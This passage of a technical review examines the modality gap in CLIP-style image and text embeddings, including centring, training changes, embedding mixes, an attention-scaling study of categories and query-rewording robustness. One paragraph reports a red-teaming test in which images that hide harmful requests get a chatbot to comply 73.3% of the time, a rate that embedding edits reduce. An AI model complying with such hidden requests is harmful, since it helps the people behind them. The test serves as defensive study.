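Shifts that aren't orthogonal to the texts do change accuracy, whether they narrow or widen the gap. Liang and colleagues moved images and texts along the full gap vector and rescaled them. Narrowing the gap raised accuracy on satellite photos from 54.1% to 56.5%, and widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%. They reported only the best shift for each dataset, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

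In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean image embedding from every image embedding and the mean text embedding from every text embedding. The share of COCO photos for which a correct caption ranked first fell from 53.4% to 43.7%. The share of captions for which the correct photo ranked first fell only from 35.4% to 34.4%.

Sharma and Saxena explain such differences by splitting the similarity score. Let v be the unit direction that best separates the modalities, βₓ an image's coordinate along it and β_y a text's coordinate. With x⊥ and y⊥ for what remains of the two vectors,

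$$x\cdot y=x_\perp\cdot y_\perp+\beta_x\beta_y$$

The effect of the last term depends on what the task compares. Zero-shot classification compares one image with several texts, so βₓ is fixed and β_y raises or lowers each class's score by its own amount. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image coordinate from each image, which changes these amounts. This would change no labels if all the class descriptions had the same coordinate, but 27.1% of the labels changed. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points because 7.8% of images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the order was preserved.

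This doesn't contradict the result of Chowers and colleagues, who moved the text embeddings along a direction they had first made orthogonal to those embeddings. Sharma and Saxena instead moved the image embeddings, along a direction in which the text embeddings vary.

Retrieval, which means finding the caption for a photo or the photo for a caption, has another weakness. Deleting an embedding's coordinate β along v leaves a vector of length √(1 − β²), and rescaling it to unit length enlarges candidates with a large coordinate more than others. Deletion and rescaling reduced average recall from 0.85 to 0.71. Restoring part of the length differences, by an amount calculated from the geometry, raised it to 0.84. A fixed correction for all models and datasets did almost as well, so the calculation is more useful for explaining the loss than for correcting it.

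A mixed search ranks images and texts together. The βₓβ_y term raises the scores of items in the query's own modality, regardless of their content. Sharma and Saxena tested queries whose correct results were all in the other modality. They rated the top ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for correct results near the top. The rating was 0.0002 with the original embeddings and 0.216 after they deleted the coordinate along v. Deleting a random direction instead had no effect.

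The next table compares four ways of "removing the gap", using matched sets of models and data. The classification column is in percentage points, and the other two use scales from 0 to 1.

| Operation | Classification | Retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average coordinate along v | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the coordinate along v | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
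| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Subtracting the full mean was best in every column, but Liu and colleagues found that it lowered one CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.6% to 60.2%. The same operation can therefore help or hurt performance on the same kind of task. Even with the means removed, Sharma and Saxena could still tell the distributions of images and texts apart in 21 of their 23 combinations of encoder and dataset.

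### Removing a few entries

Schrodi and colleagues closed the gap between image and text embeddings by setting entries of the embeddings to zero. They started with the entries whose averages differed most between images and texts, and two of these were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. As they set more entries to zero, the gap shrank gradually. Retrieval performance dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered.

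They illustrate the drop with an image and two texts of four numbers each:

| | Embedding | Cosine with the image | First entry removed | First two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3) | – | – | – |
| Matching text | (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) | 0.995 | 0.822 | 0.993 |
| Other text | (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45) | 0.975 | 0.917 | 0.986 |

The first entry dominates all three vectors, so both texts initially point in nearly the same direction as the image. Without it, the cosine depends on the small entries, and the other text is closer to the image. Removing the second entry as well restores the original order. Before either entry is removed, the first makes up 0.9996 of the matching text's length but only 0.946 of the other's. The two texts therefore differ along the deleted direction, and the guarantee for orthogonal shifts doesn't apply. In the real experiment, the gap shrinks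 at both steps, but its size doesn't show which matches have changed.

Schrodi and colleagues suggest that simple corrections fail because images and texts order their neighbours differently. They averaged the embeddings of each class and compared the two orders on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.50 on two larger sets of classes, which is what two unrelated orders would give. If the orders are unrelated, knowing that "bear" is nearer to "pig" than to "banana" among photos would not help predict their order among words. This result is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that image and text embeddings both follow the WordNet taxonomy.

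### Closing the gap during training

A shift moves every text embedding in the same way, but training can move each one separately. Grassucci and colleagues added two terms to the contrastive loss. One pulls each image and its caption together, and the other spreads the midpoints of the pairs over the sphere, which stops all the embeddings from collapsing into one place.

They tested the models by retrieval and by clustering, in which an algorithm groups images and texts together without knowing their categories. V-measure scores the groups from 0 to 100. It is high when each group contains one category and each category stays in one group. These are the results on COCO:

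| Training | Gap | Average cosine of matching pairs | V-measure | Right match ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, learned temperature | 0.47 | 0.34 | 12.98 | 74.6% |
| Contrastive loss, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 0.63 | 12.99 | 73.2% |
| With the two added terms | 0.03 | 0.77 | 23.63 | 70.3% |

Clustering improved greatly, while retrieval fell by 4.3 points. A fall of that size would matter to many users, though Grassucci and colleagues describe retrieval as barely affected. On a set of short videos, clustering V-measure rose from 23.3 to 32.1, and text-video retrieval fell from 34.2% to 32.8%.

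An orthogonal gap between image and text embeddings can change clustering more than retrieval. Retrieving a caption for a bear photo involves comparing only the photo's distances to texts, and the gap adds the same amount to each squared distance, so their ranking stays the same. Clustering photos and words together also involves comparing the bear photo's distance to the word "bear" with its distance to a pig photo, and the gap lengthens only the distance to the word.

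Suppose the two photos are 0.6 apart, the two words are also 0.6 apart, and an orthogonal gap of 0.82 separates photos from words. K-means, a standard clustering method, groups points to minimise their total squared distance from their group's centre. Grouping by animal gives a total of 4 × 0.41² = 0.67, and grouping by modality gives 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, so k-means puts the photos in one group and the words in the other. If the gap shrinks to 0.4, the total for grouping by animal falls to 0.16, so k-means groups by animal instead. Each photo's nearest word is the right one in both cases.

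Grassucci and colleagues make this argument with a formula that moves images and texts by the same vector, which would leave all distances unchanged. The argument works if images and texts instead move in opposite directions, each by half the gap. Every item's squared distance from the centre of its category then changes by a quarter of the squared gap.

The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, though. In the table, a fixed temperature removed three-quarters of the gap without improving clustering. Liu and colleagues found much the same when they subtracted the means after training. This cut the distance between the average image and the average text by 97%, but the adjusted Rand index for clustering, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect grouping, fell slightly from 0.318 to 0.306. Matching pairs still had an average cosine of only about 0.32, so most images remained far from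 their own texts. By contrast, Grassucci and colleagues raised V-measure by 17.5 points on the video collection by shifting embeddings after training. The two tests used different models, data and measures, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to give image and text embeddings a similar internal arrangement as well as similar means. With a strong setting, the clustering index rose to 0.516, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.6% to 54.9%. With a mild setting, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but the index rose only to 0.330.

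Mager and colleagues show that any drop in accuracy depends on how training closes the gap between image and text embeddings. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and replaced a few of the mismatched image-text pairs in the loss with mismatched image-image and text-text pairs. The gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, the share of photos for which the model ranked the right caption first stayed at 75.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.9% to 54.0%.

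Raising the temperature to 0.70 instead reduced the gap to 0.02 but hurt performance far more. The right caption came first for only 49.7% of photos, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 15.5%. Accuracy on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 fell only from 84.7% to 80.2%. A high temperature seems to preserve broad categories better than fine ones, although choosing among ten classes is also easier than choosing among a thousand.

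### What happens to "bear", "pig" and "banana"

Most of these experiments compare images with texts, so the order of the three words among themselves needs a separate argument. Moving all texts by the same vector doesn't change the distance between any two of them, so only rescaling can change the order of the words.

If the shift is exactly orthogonal, rescaling can't change the order of the cosines between texts either. Suppose all the texts share a component that makes up half of their squared length, and the shift removes it. After rescaling, each cosine t becomes 2t − 1. The cosines of 0.80 for bear and pig, 0.70 for bear and banana, and 0.68 for pig and banana become 0.60, 0.40 and 0.36. "Bear" is still nearer to "pig" than to "banana", and the margin doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The difference between the within-category and across-category averages also doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22. But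 a fixed cut-off of 0.65 would now reject all three pairs.

Real texts don't share a component exactly, and Sharma and Saxena come closest to measuring the effect of this. They ranked items of the same modality before and after each operation. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.896 after deleting the coordinate along v and 0.796 after subtracting the full mean. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of candidates in seven changed places after the deletion and one in five after the subtraction. Orders with small margins, such as whether "dog" is nearer to "cat" or to "guide dog", are the most likely to flip.

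None of these studies counted such flips for named categories, or after closing the gap in training. Grassucci and colleagues checked only that classifiers could still recognise categories within each modality. With text alone, a linear classifier reached 48.5% accuracy before the gap was closed and 50.0% after, but because such a classifier learns its own weights, it can succeed even if many triplet orders have changed.

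The results therefore bear on different senses of robustness:

| Evidence | What it tests | Items compared |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines of matching pairs, from Grassucci and colleagues | Similarity values | An image and its own text |
| Noise and quantisation, from Chowers and colleagues | Order | One image and several texts |
| Changed labels, from Sharma and Saxena | Order | One image and several texts |
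| Rank correlations, from Sharma and Saxena | Order | Items of one modality |
| Clustering, from Grassucci and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues | Within-category against across-category distances, indirectly | Images and texts together |

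## Changing how much text and images contribute

A search query can combine a photo with a phrase, and a web page a picture with a caption. The usual representation of such a combination is a weighted average of the image and text embeddings, where the weight sets how much each modality contributes. Like a shift along the gap vector, averaging adds a vector to every text embedding, so it can disturb category structure in similar ways.

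### Adding one picture to every word

Suppose we average the embedding of each of the words "bear", "pig" and "banana" with the embedding of the same picture. Rescaling the mixed embeddings doesn't change the cosines between them, so we can give the text embeddings length 1 and the added image vector length r. If the original embeddings are equally long, r is 1 for equal weights and about 0.01 for a mix of 99% text and 1% image.

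Take two text embeddings with cosine s, and suppose the shared vector is orthogonal to both. Adding it raises their dot product from s to s + r² and the squared length of each from 1 to 1 + r². The new cosine is

$$\frac{s+r^2}{1+r^2}$$

With r = 1, cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.9 and 0.8. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them halves from 0.20 to 0.10. Each cosine moves the same fraction of the way to 1, so low cosines rise more than high ones. Pairs from different categories therefore gain more than pairs from the same category, even though the shared vector contains no information about either kind of pair. With r = 0.01, a cosine of 0.8 rises only to 0.80002.

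If the shared vector isn't orthogonal to the words, the order can flip. In this invented example, r is again 1, and in the last column the dot products of the shared vector with "bear", "pig" and "banana" are 0, −0.2 and 0.2:

| | Before | After adding an orthogonal vector | After adding a vector that favours "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear–pig | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.839 |
| bear–banana | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.849 |
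| Margin for "bear" | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.010 |

"Banana" points partly towards the shared vector and "pig" partly away from it. Adding that vector raises the dot product with "bear" from 0.66 to 1.86 for "banana", but only from 0.70 to 1.50 for "pig". It also makes "banana" longer, and dividing by its length removes most, but not all, of this advantage. For cosines near 0.7 and r = 1, a difference of about 0.25 between the two words' dot products with the shared vector is enough to reverse a margin of 0.04.

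### Adding a different picture to each word

Usually each text comes with its own picture. Let t and i be the text and image embeddings of one item, t′ and i′ those of another, and α the weight of the text. The dot product of the two mixes is

$$\alpha^2\,t\cdot t'+(1-\alpha)^2\,i\cdot i'+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(t\cdot i'+i\cdot t')$$

The similarity between two mixed embeddings combines text-text, image-image and image-text similarities, with the first two weighted by the squares of the text and image weights. If the text and image similarities give different orders, the weights determine which order the mix follows.

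For example, Xue and colleagues found that in CLIP's text space "dog" has a cosine of 0.912 with "cat" and 0.855 with "guide dog". Suppose the corresponding cosines between photos were 0.80 and 0.90, and every image-text cosine were 0.25. "Dog" would then be nearer to "cat" in a mix with more than 57% text, and nearer to "guide dog" in a mix with less. Changing the mix would reverse the order without changing either encoder, because the text and image embeddings already order the two categories differently.

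### How the weight affects search

Jang, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Spherical Linear Interpolation and Text-Anchoring for Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval*, measured the effect of the weight on searches that start from a photo and a written change to it. They mixed the two embeddings by spherical interpolation, which moves along the arc between them on the sphere:

$$c=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,i+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,t$$

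Here θ is the angle between the photo's embedding i and the text's embedding t. The query is the photo alone at α = 0 and the text alone at α = 1. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026) notes that a weighted average of i and t, scaled back to length 1, follows the same arc. The average reaches each point at a slightly different weight. For example, if the photo and the text have a cosine of 0.25, α = 0.8 gives the same direction as an average with 77% text.

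These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14, the model used in the bear, pig and banana experiment below. The CIRCO score is a mean average precision over the top five results, and the other three scores are percentages of queries.

| Test | Text weight in the mix | Photo alone | Text alone | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCO, 123,403 photos to search | 0.8 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 8.76 |
| FashionIQ, right item in the top ten | 0.8 | 8.2 | 18.8 | 27.0 |
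| CIRR, right photo ranked first | 0.9 | 7.3 | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| CIRR, ranked first within a small group of similar photos | 0.9 | 20.8 | 60.4 | 57.7 |

On CIRCO, results improved as the text weight rose to 0.8 and dropped sharply at 1.0. The mix outperforms both of its parts in the first three rows. Ricci and colleagues show that, for any two vectors of length 1, this can happen only if the ideal query direction, projected onto the plane of the two vectors, lies between them. They applied this condition to embeddings of one query from two models, but the geometry doesn't depend on where the vectors come from.

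The last row is an exception. When the candidates already resemble the photo, the photo can't help distinguish them, and giving it 10% of the weight lowers the score by 2.7 points compared with text alone. A weight that improves search through a whole collection can therefore make it harder to tell similar candidates apart. Jang and colleagues chose different weights for different datasets and published the CIRCO curve for the test queries themselves, so the advantage of the best weight may be somewhat overstated.

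Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of its similarity to the photo and its similarity to the text, and whichever weighted similarity varies more between candidates has more influence on the ranking. A text weight of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the text determines 80% of the ranking. If similarities to the photo had a standard deviation of 0.10 and similarities to the text had one of 0.025, that weight would give both equal influence.

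The position of the image embeddings matters as much as the weight. Jang and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained a small set of additional image-encoder parameters on captioned photos, which moved the image embeddings towards those of their captions. With the weight kept at 0.8, the CIRCO score rose from 8.76 to 18.46. When they froze the image encoder and moved the text embeddings instead, the score fell to 7.54.

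### Documents that combine a picture and a caption

The documents being searched can also combine text and images. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used text queries to search documents that each had a picture and a caption, and varied the caption's weight from 0 to 1. With the original embeddings, results were usually best at a weight of 0 or 1, which ignores either the captions or the pictures. After they subtracted each modality's mean from its embeddings, an intermediate weight beat both extremes. This held for OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on four datasets.

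Li and colleagues suggest that the modality gap pushes the averages into a poor region of the space. A more specific but untested explanation is that the averages differ in length. When only text or only images contribute, every document vector has length 1. When both contribute, the average is longer for documents whose picture and caption agree, and the cosine divides by that length.

Suppose the picture and caption embeddings have a cosine of 0.35 in the right document and 0.15 in a wrong one. Their equal-weight averages then have lengths of 0.82 and 0.76. If the averages' dot products with the query are 0.40 and 0.38, their cosines with the query are 0.49 and 0.50, so the wrong document ranks higher. Most of each dot product may come from components that all documents share. If we subtract 0.35 from both dot products to remove that shared part, and divide by the same lengths, the scores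 become 0.06 and 0.04, and the right document ranks higher.

Search quality also depends on the proportion of text and images in the collection. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced a growing share of text documents with screenshots of the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, search quality was 0.22 with text only, 0.02 with 99% screenshots and 0.36 with screenshots only. Each text or screenshot kept the same embedding throughout, so the drop came from the mix of documents and not from any change in similarities. At 99%, the few remaining text documents filled the top places, relevant or not, because a text query has a higher cosine similarity with almost any text than with a screenshot. When the researchers set every screenshot's similarity to zero, search quality followed nearly the same curve.

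Subtracting the means flattened the curve. It also raised CLIP ViT-L/14's average score from 0.48 to 0.63 on four collections that mixed images, texts and documents containing both.

### Which entries belong to text and which to images

A weight applied to a whole embedding treats all its entries alike. Another approach is to find out which entries each modality uses most and to change only those. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, which appeared in the Findings of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, give each entry d a modality dominance score, averaged over M image-caption pairs:

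$$R(d)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{|x_k^{(d)}|}{|x_k^{(d)}|+|y_k^{(d)}|}$$

If an entry is 0.06 for a photo and −0.02 for its caption, the pair contributes 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, to the entry's score. An entry counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise.

The published counts don't fit this definition well. For a large OpenCLIP model, Yan and colleagues list 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal entries, although they describe the cross-modal ones as the majority. By this definition, the image-dominant and text-dominant counts together put 96% of scores more than one standard deviation from the average, compared with about 32% in a bell-shaped distribution. This is possible only if nearly all of those scores are just over one standard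 deviation away.

To check the labels, they set each group of entries to zero and trained a simple classifier on the rest. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random entries.

| Entries removed | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 426 random | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 text-dominant | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random | 75.6% | 69.3% |

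The differences are in the expected direction but at most 1 percentage point. The classifier loses no more than 3 points when more than half of all entries are removed. Category information therefore seems to be spread across the embedding rather than held in a separate text part. However, the classifier learns new weights after each removal, so these results don't show whether plain cosines would keep their order.

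Two other tests produced larger effects. Yan and colleagues mixed the embedding of a horse photo into the request "Please draw an animal" for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Changing only text-dominant entries produced pictures of a clear horse without the photo's background, while changing only image-dominant entries carried over more of the photo's colours and textures. These are a few selected pictures, so they illustrate the idea more than they measure it.

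The other test used harmless-looking images that hid harmful requests, and a chatbot complied with 73.3% of them. Yan and colleagues then altered the images so that selected embedding entries matched those of a harmless image. The compliance rate fell to 24.9% when they matched text-dominant entries, 62.7% for image-dominant entries and 54.3% for random ones. The content of the request seems to depend much more on the text-dominant entries.

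The number of features that appear specific to text or images also depends partly on the method used to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most of these directions respond mainly to one modality, but that related image and text directions point in similar ways and tend to become active for matching inputs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next, and found more directions that respond to both modalities, such as one that responds to both a picture of a zebra and the words for it.

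### The experiment behind the bear, the pig and the banana

Skipper, Kuc and colleagues (2024), in *The age of spiritual machines*, changed the encoders themselves to test a theory of human consciousness in which language divides experience into categories. On this theory, psychedelic drugs and meditation weaken the divisions, which may be why people report feeling at one with everything. If the theory is right, a model with less attention to language should confuse categories.

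Skipper and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 and FLAVA, which also has layers that process text and images together. In each encoder, attention passes information between parts of the input using three sets of weights, called query, key and value. The researchers multiplied all three sets by one factor in the text encoder and by another in the image encoder. Both factors ranged from −5 to 5. They tried 2,013 pairs of factors, consisting of 13 fixed pairs and 500 spread evenly over each of the four combinations of positive and negative.

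The main test compared statements from psychological questionnaires with longer texts that GPT-2, an older language model, had written in response to them. The statements came from scales for anxiety, unity, loss of self and other states. The unmodified model embedded each statement, and the modified model embedded each response. Both embeddings combined the text with a plain black image, which represented closed eyes. The statement's embedding was 99% text and 1% image, and the response's was 50% of each.

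Similarity fell most when both factors were negative. Texts about unity, spiritual experience and loss of self kept more of their similarity at negative text factors than texts about anxiety did, and the pattern was much the same in FLAVA. Skipper and colleagues located such differences by interpolating the results onto a grid of 2,500 points and running statistical tests on blocks of neighbouring points. Interpolated neighbours aren't independent observations, so these tests overstate the certainty of the differences.

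The category test used the names of objects from 16 categories, such as animals, furniture and vehicles. For each pair of factors, Skipper and colleagues computed the average cosine between objects in the same category and between objects in different categories. They report little change within categories but marked blurring between them, most of all at strongly negative text factors. They give "bear" and "pig" as an example of two words in the same category and "banana" as a word from a different one, but don't publish the cosines for these words.

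The paper concludes that language keeps categories apart in these models, and perhaps in people. It also acknowledges several limits. The models aren't direct analogues of the brain and have no bodies. The main test is partly circular because it compared GPT-2's responses with the same statements used to generate them. There were only two altered models, and neither produced its own text.

### How large the effect is

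Skipper and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the averages, with R² = 0.582. The coefficient was −0.0109 for the text factor and 0.0070 for the image factor, with interactions of 0.0165 and −0.0065 for the type of pair. Their conclusion, that the factors affected similarity across categories more than within them, implies that the first two numbers apply to pairs across categories. Adding the interactions gives the slopes within categories:

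| Factor | Pairs | Change in cosine per unit | Change from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Across categories | −0.0109 | −0.109 |
| Text | Within a category | +0.0056 | +0.056 |
| Image | Across categories | +0.0070 | +0.070 |
| Image | Within a category | +0.0005 | +0.005 |

When the text factor falls from 5 to −5, the fitted cosine rises by 0.109 across categories and falls by 0.056 within them, so the difference between the two shrinks by 0.165. When the factor falls from its normal value of 1 to 0, the difference shrinks by only 0.0165.

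These figures hold if the regression predicts the cosine itself, as the paper's wording suggests. The accompanying heat maps instead show "degradation" from the unmodified model and don't indicate whether that means a rise or a fall. A fall in similarity across categories would mean that the categories had moved apart, not blurred together.

Almost all of the regression's R² of 0.582 comes from the constant difference between pairs within a category and pairs across categories, not from the two factors. The published t-values give each coefficient's standard error. If the factors are spread evenly from −5 to 5, these standard errors imply a typical residual of about 0.13. The factors' slopes then explain about 2% of the total variance, and the constant difference explains about 56%.

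The typical residual is thus larger than the fitted effect of the whole text range. A straight line cannot describe most of what the factors do. Skipper and colleagues rejected linear regression for their questionnaire results for the same reason and used curves instead.

By the same calculation, the average difference between the two types of pair is about 0.31. If pairs within a category have the higher cosines, the fitted line still puts their average 0.19 higher at the most blurred corner, where the text factor is −5 and the image factor is 5, so the category structure of the averages weakens but survives.

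The regression has 4,028 observations, almost exactly two for each pair of factors, so it seems to cover only one of the two models. Each observation is an average over many pairs of words, so it can't show whether any triplet flipped.

### A negative factor doesn't mean less language

Given how attention works, a text factor of −5 probably doesn't produce the least attention to language, although Skipper and colleagues treat it as if it does. The argument that follows is an analysis of their method, not a published result.

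A text encoder works on tokens, which are words or word fragments. In each layer, the query, key and value weights turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score. Exponentiating a token's scores and dividing each result by their total gives shares that add up to 1, as in the contrastive loss. The token then receives an average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares.

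A factor f multiplies both the query and the key, so it multiplies the score by f². It also multiplies the value by f. For a token with initial scores of 2 and 1 for two other tokens, the first layer would change as follows:

| Factor | Scores | Shares | Values multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 and 25 | 100% and 0% | 5 |
| 1 (unmodified) | 2 and 1 | 73% and 27% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 56% and 44% | 0.5 |
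| 0 | 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| −1 | 2 and 1 | 73% and 27% | −1 |
| −5 | 50 and 25 | 100% and 0% | −5 |

A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and only factors between 0 and 1 weaken the exchange of information between tokens. A factor of −5 concentrates attention on one token as strongly as a factor of 5 does, but also reverses that token's contribution. Reversed contributions did not occur in training, so later layers may produce poor embeddings regardless of how much information about the word reaches them.

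The text slope in the regression therefore mostly compares reversed values with unreversed ones. About 200 of the 2,013 settings have a text factor between 0 and 1, and about 20 have both factors in that range. Those few settings are the most directly relevant to the theory.

The squared factor is exact only if the biases are scaled too. In a modified copy of Hugging Face's CLIP code, the query, key and value layers each add a bias, a learned constant, after multiplying by the weights. Skipper and colleagues, who used Hugging Face's software, say they scaled the weights but don't mention the biases. If the biases stayed the same, part of each score would change in proportion to f instead of f², and a negative f would also alter which tokens receive the most attention.

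CLIP's text encoder attends only to parts of the text, and its image encoder only to parts of the image, so a smaller text factor doesn't shift attention from the text to the image. In this experiment, the 50/50 average sets each modality's nominal share, which stays the same whatever the factors are. FLAVA's joint layers let text and images interact, so the idea of shifting attention fits that model better.

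### What happens at a factor of zero

CLIP computes a text's embedding from the vector of a special token at the end of the text. Attention is the only step that moves information from the word to this token, because every other step processes each token separately. At a text factor of 0, the end token therefore receives nothing specific to the word, even if the biases are unscaled, because they are the same for every word.

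The text embedding then depends only on the position of the end token, and so on the number of tokens before it. If "bear", "pig" and "banana" are one token each, their text embeddings are identical. All three pairwise cosine similarities are 1, so "bear" is no nearer to "pig" than to "banana". Two-token names would also share a single embedding, different from the one for one-token names.

Removing all communication between tokens therefore erases the categories by making words identical, which would also erase the difference between a bear and a pig. This is little evidence that language has a special role in keeping categories apart, since any encoder that ignores its input would have the same effect. A regression line can't show the effect, because similarity should peak near 0 and a line can only rise or fall across the whole range.

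As similarities rise towards 1, they also change by unequal amounts. A pair that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, while a pair that starts at 0.6 can gain 0.4. We would therefore expect almost any damage that makes all embeddings more alike to change similarities little within categories and a lot across them.

### The black image as a shared vector

Every word in the category test appears to have been paired with the same black image, as in the main test. At any one setting, the image encoder therefore adds the same vector to every word's embedding, and the mixing formula applies. If that vector is orthogonal to the text embeddings, it raises cosines between categories more than cosines within them, although no word loses any information.

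The image factor can be used to check this. In CLIP, it can't affect how the text encoder represents a bear or a banana, and neither is shown to the image encoder. It can change only the length and direction of the shared vector. In the regression, it still raises similarity across categories by 0.070 over its full range, but similarity within categories by only 0.005. If the regression describes CLIP, this part of the blurring comes from the black image alone. The image factor's effect on the difference between within-category and cross-category similarity is about 40% as large as the text factor's.

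How much the black image compresses the cosines depends on the lengths of the text and image vectors. CLIP's functions for returning text and image features separately don't scale them to length 1, and Skipper and colleagues worked mainly with unscaled vectors. An equally weighted average can therefore be mostly image or mostly text, depending on which vector is longer.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured unscaled embeddings of COCO photos and captions from the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. After they subtracted the mean image embedding, the lengths of the image embeddings averaged 7.59 and varied little. The mean image embedding was 0.94 times as long as the typical spread around it, so a typical image embedding has a length of about 10.4 before the subtraction. For texts, the mean was 1.03 times the spread.

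These figures don't determine r for Skipper and colleagues' experiment, which used a larger model and an unusual picture. The altered factors may also have changed both lengths. If the black image's vector were orthogonal to the text vectors and 1.5 times as long, all differences between cosines would shrink to 31% of their original size. If it were half as long as the text vectors, the differences would shrink only to 80%.

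Skipper and colleagues don't say whether the category baseline from the unmodified model used the 50/50 mix of the responses or the 99/1 mix of the statements. If it used the 99/1 mix, the baseline cosines would be almost pure text similarities, and the change to equal weights alone could blur the categories, even with both factors at 1. This would distort the reported change from the baseline but not the regression slopes, which compare modified models with one another. According to the paper, the code is available in Google Colab, so checking it would show how they handled the baseline and the biases.

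### Separating lost language from general damage

No independent replication seems to have been published. A useful one would start with the text embeddings alone, without the black image, and use text factors between 0 and 1. It would scale only the value weights and their biases, so the attention scores in the first layer would stay the same and each token would receive less from the others.

The essential control is to add random noise to the text encoder's weights, adjusting its strength until the embeddings move as far from their original positions, on average, as they did with the smaller factor. If both treatments blur the categories equally, reducing the flow of information between tokens has no special effect.

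To test whether language matters more than vision, the experiment also needs photos of the same objects, because a special effect of that kind wouldn't show this by itself. The researcher would weaken the image encoder in the same way and compare how well the image and text embeddings keep the categories apart. The theory predicts that weakening the text encoder will blur the categories more than an equal amount of damage to the image encoder. In a model with separate encoders, weakening one can't change the other's embeddings, so testing how language organises vision would require a model such as FLAVA, or new training with poorer captions.

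The results should include triplet orders and margins for named words, or a count of violations of hierarchical angular separation. Comparing 1 − cos before and after the change can also distinguish compression from rearrangement. Adding an orthogonal shared vector divides 1 − cos by the same number for every pair, so 0.2 and 0.4 might become 0.1 and 0.2. If all pairs follow this pattern, the categories have only moved closer together, and "bear" is still nearer to "pig" than to "banana". If they don't, the size of the departures shows which words have moved relative to one another.

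## Changing the wording or the picture

The experiments so far changed the vectors or the encoders, but people who use a finished model change only its inputs. One person types "a bear" and another types "a photo of a bear", and photos of bears also vary. If the meaning stays the same, "bear" should stay nearer to "pig" than to "banana". Most studies of rewording instead measure how much a list of search results changes.

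### Rewording a video search

In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) searched over a million still frames from web videos, using 190 queries from the TRECVID video-search evaluations. They tested seven models. Five were CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. One had extra training on misspelled text, and one used a large language model as its text encoder.

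Each query was edited in three ways. Lexical edits changed punctuation, capitals or single letters. Syntactic edits cut the query down to its nouns or keywords, sometimes shuffling them. Semantic edits replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole query.

Their simplest measure, overlap@k, is the share of the first k results that the original and edited queries have in common. If seven of the first ten frames are the same, overlap@10 is 0.7. A second measure, instability, combines the overlaps at all depths and gives most weight to the top of the list:

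$$\text{instability}=1-(1-p)\sum_{k}p^{\,k-1}\,\text{overlap@}k,\qquad p=0.99$$

In its standard form, instability is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. The formula printed in the paper has an extra division by k, which would give identical rankings an instability of 0.95. The published baseline of 0.568 must therefore come from another version, presumably the standard one.

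Synonyms, paraphrases and keyword extraction changed the rankings most. Lexical edits had less effect, although even punctuation edits changed some results. The model with the language-model encoder was most robust to paraphrases but did poorly when queries were cut to keywords. Some change in the rankings is reasonable in that case, because "bear fish river" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "a brown bear catching fish in a river".

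Overlap can be low even when the categories are intact. A million frames may include hundreds of bears with nearly equal scores. If a paraphrase replaces the top ten frames with ten other bear frames, overlap@10 falls to 0, even though every result still shows a bear.

### The brittleness index

Larger movements of the query embedding tend to change the ranking more. Tran and Rossetto therefore divide instability by the size of the movement to find edits with a disproportionate effect:

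$$B=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times D}{d}\right)$$

Here d is the cosine distance, 1 − cos, between the original and edited queries, and D is the average cosine distance between different queries. These invented figures, with D = 0.5, show how it works:

| Edit | Cosine distance d | Instability | Brittleness B |
|---|---|---|---|
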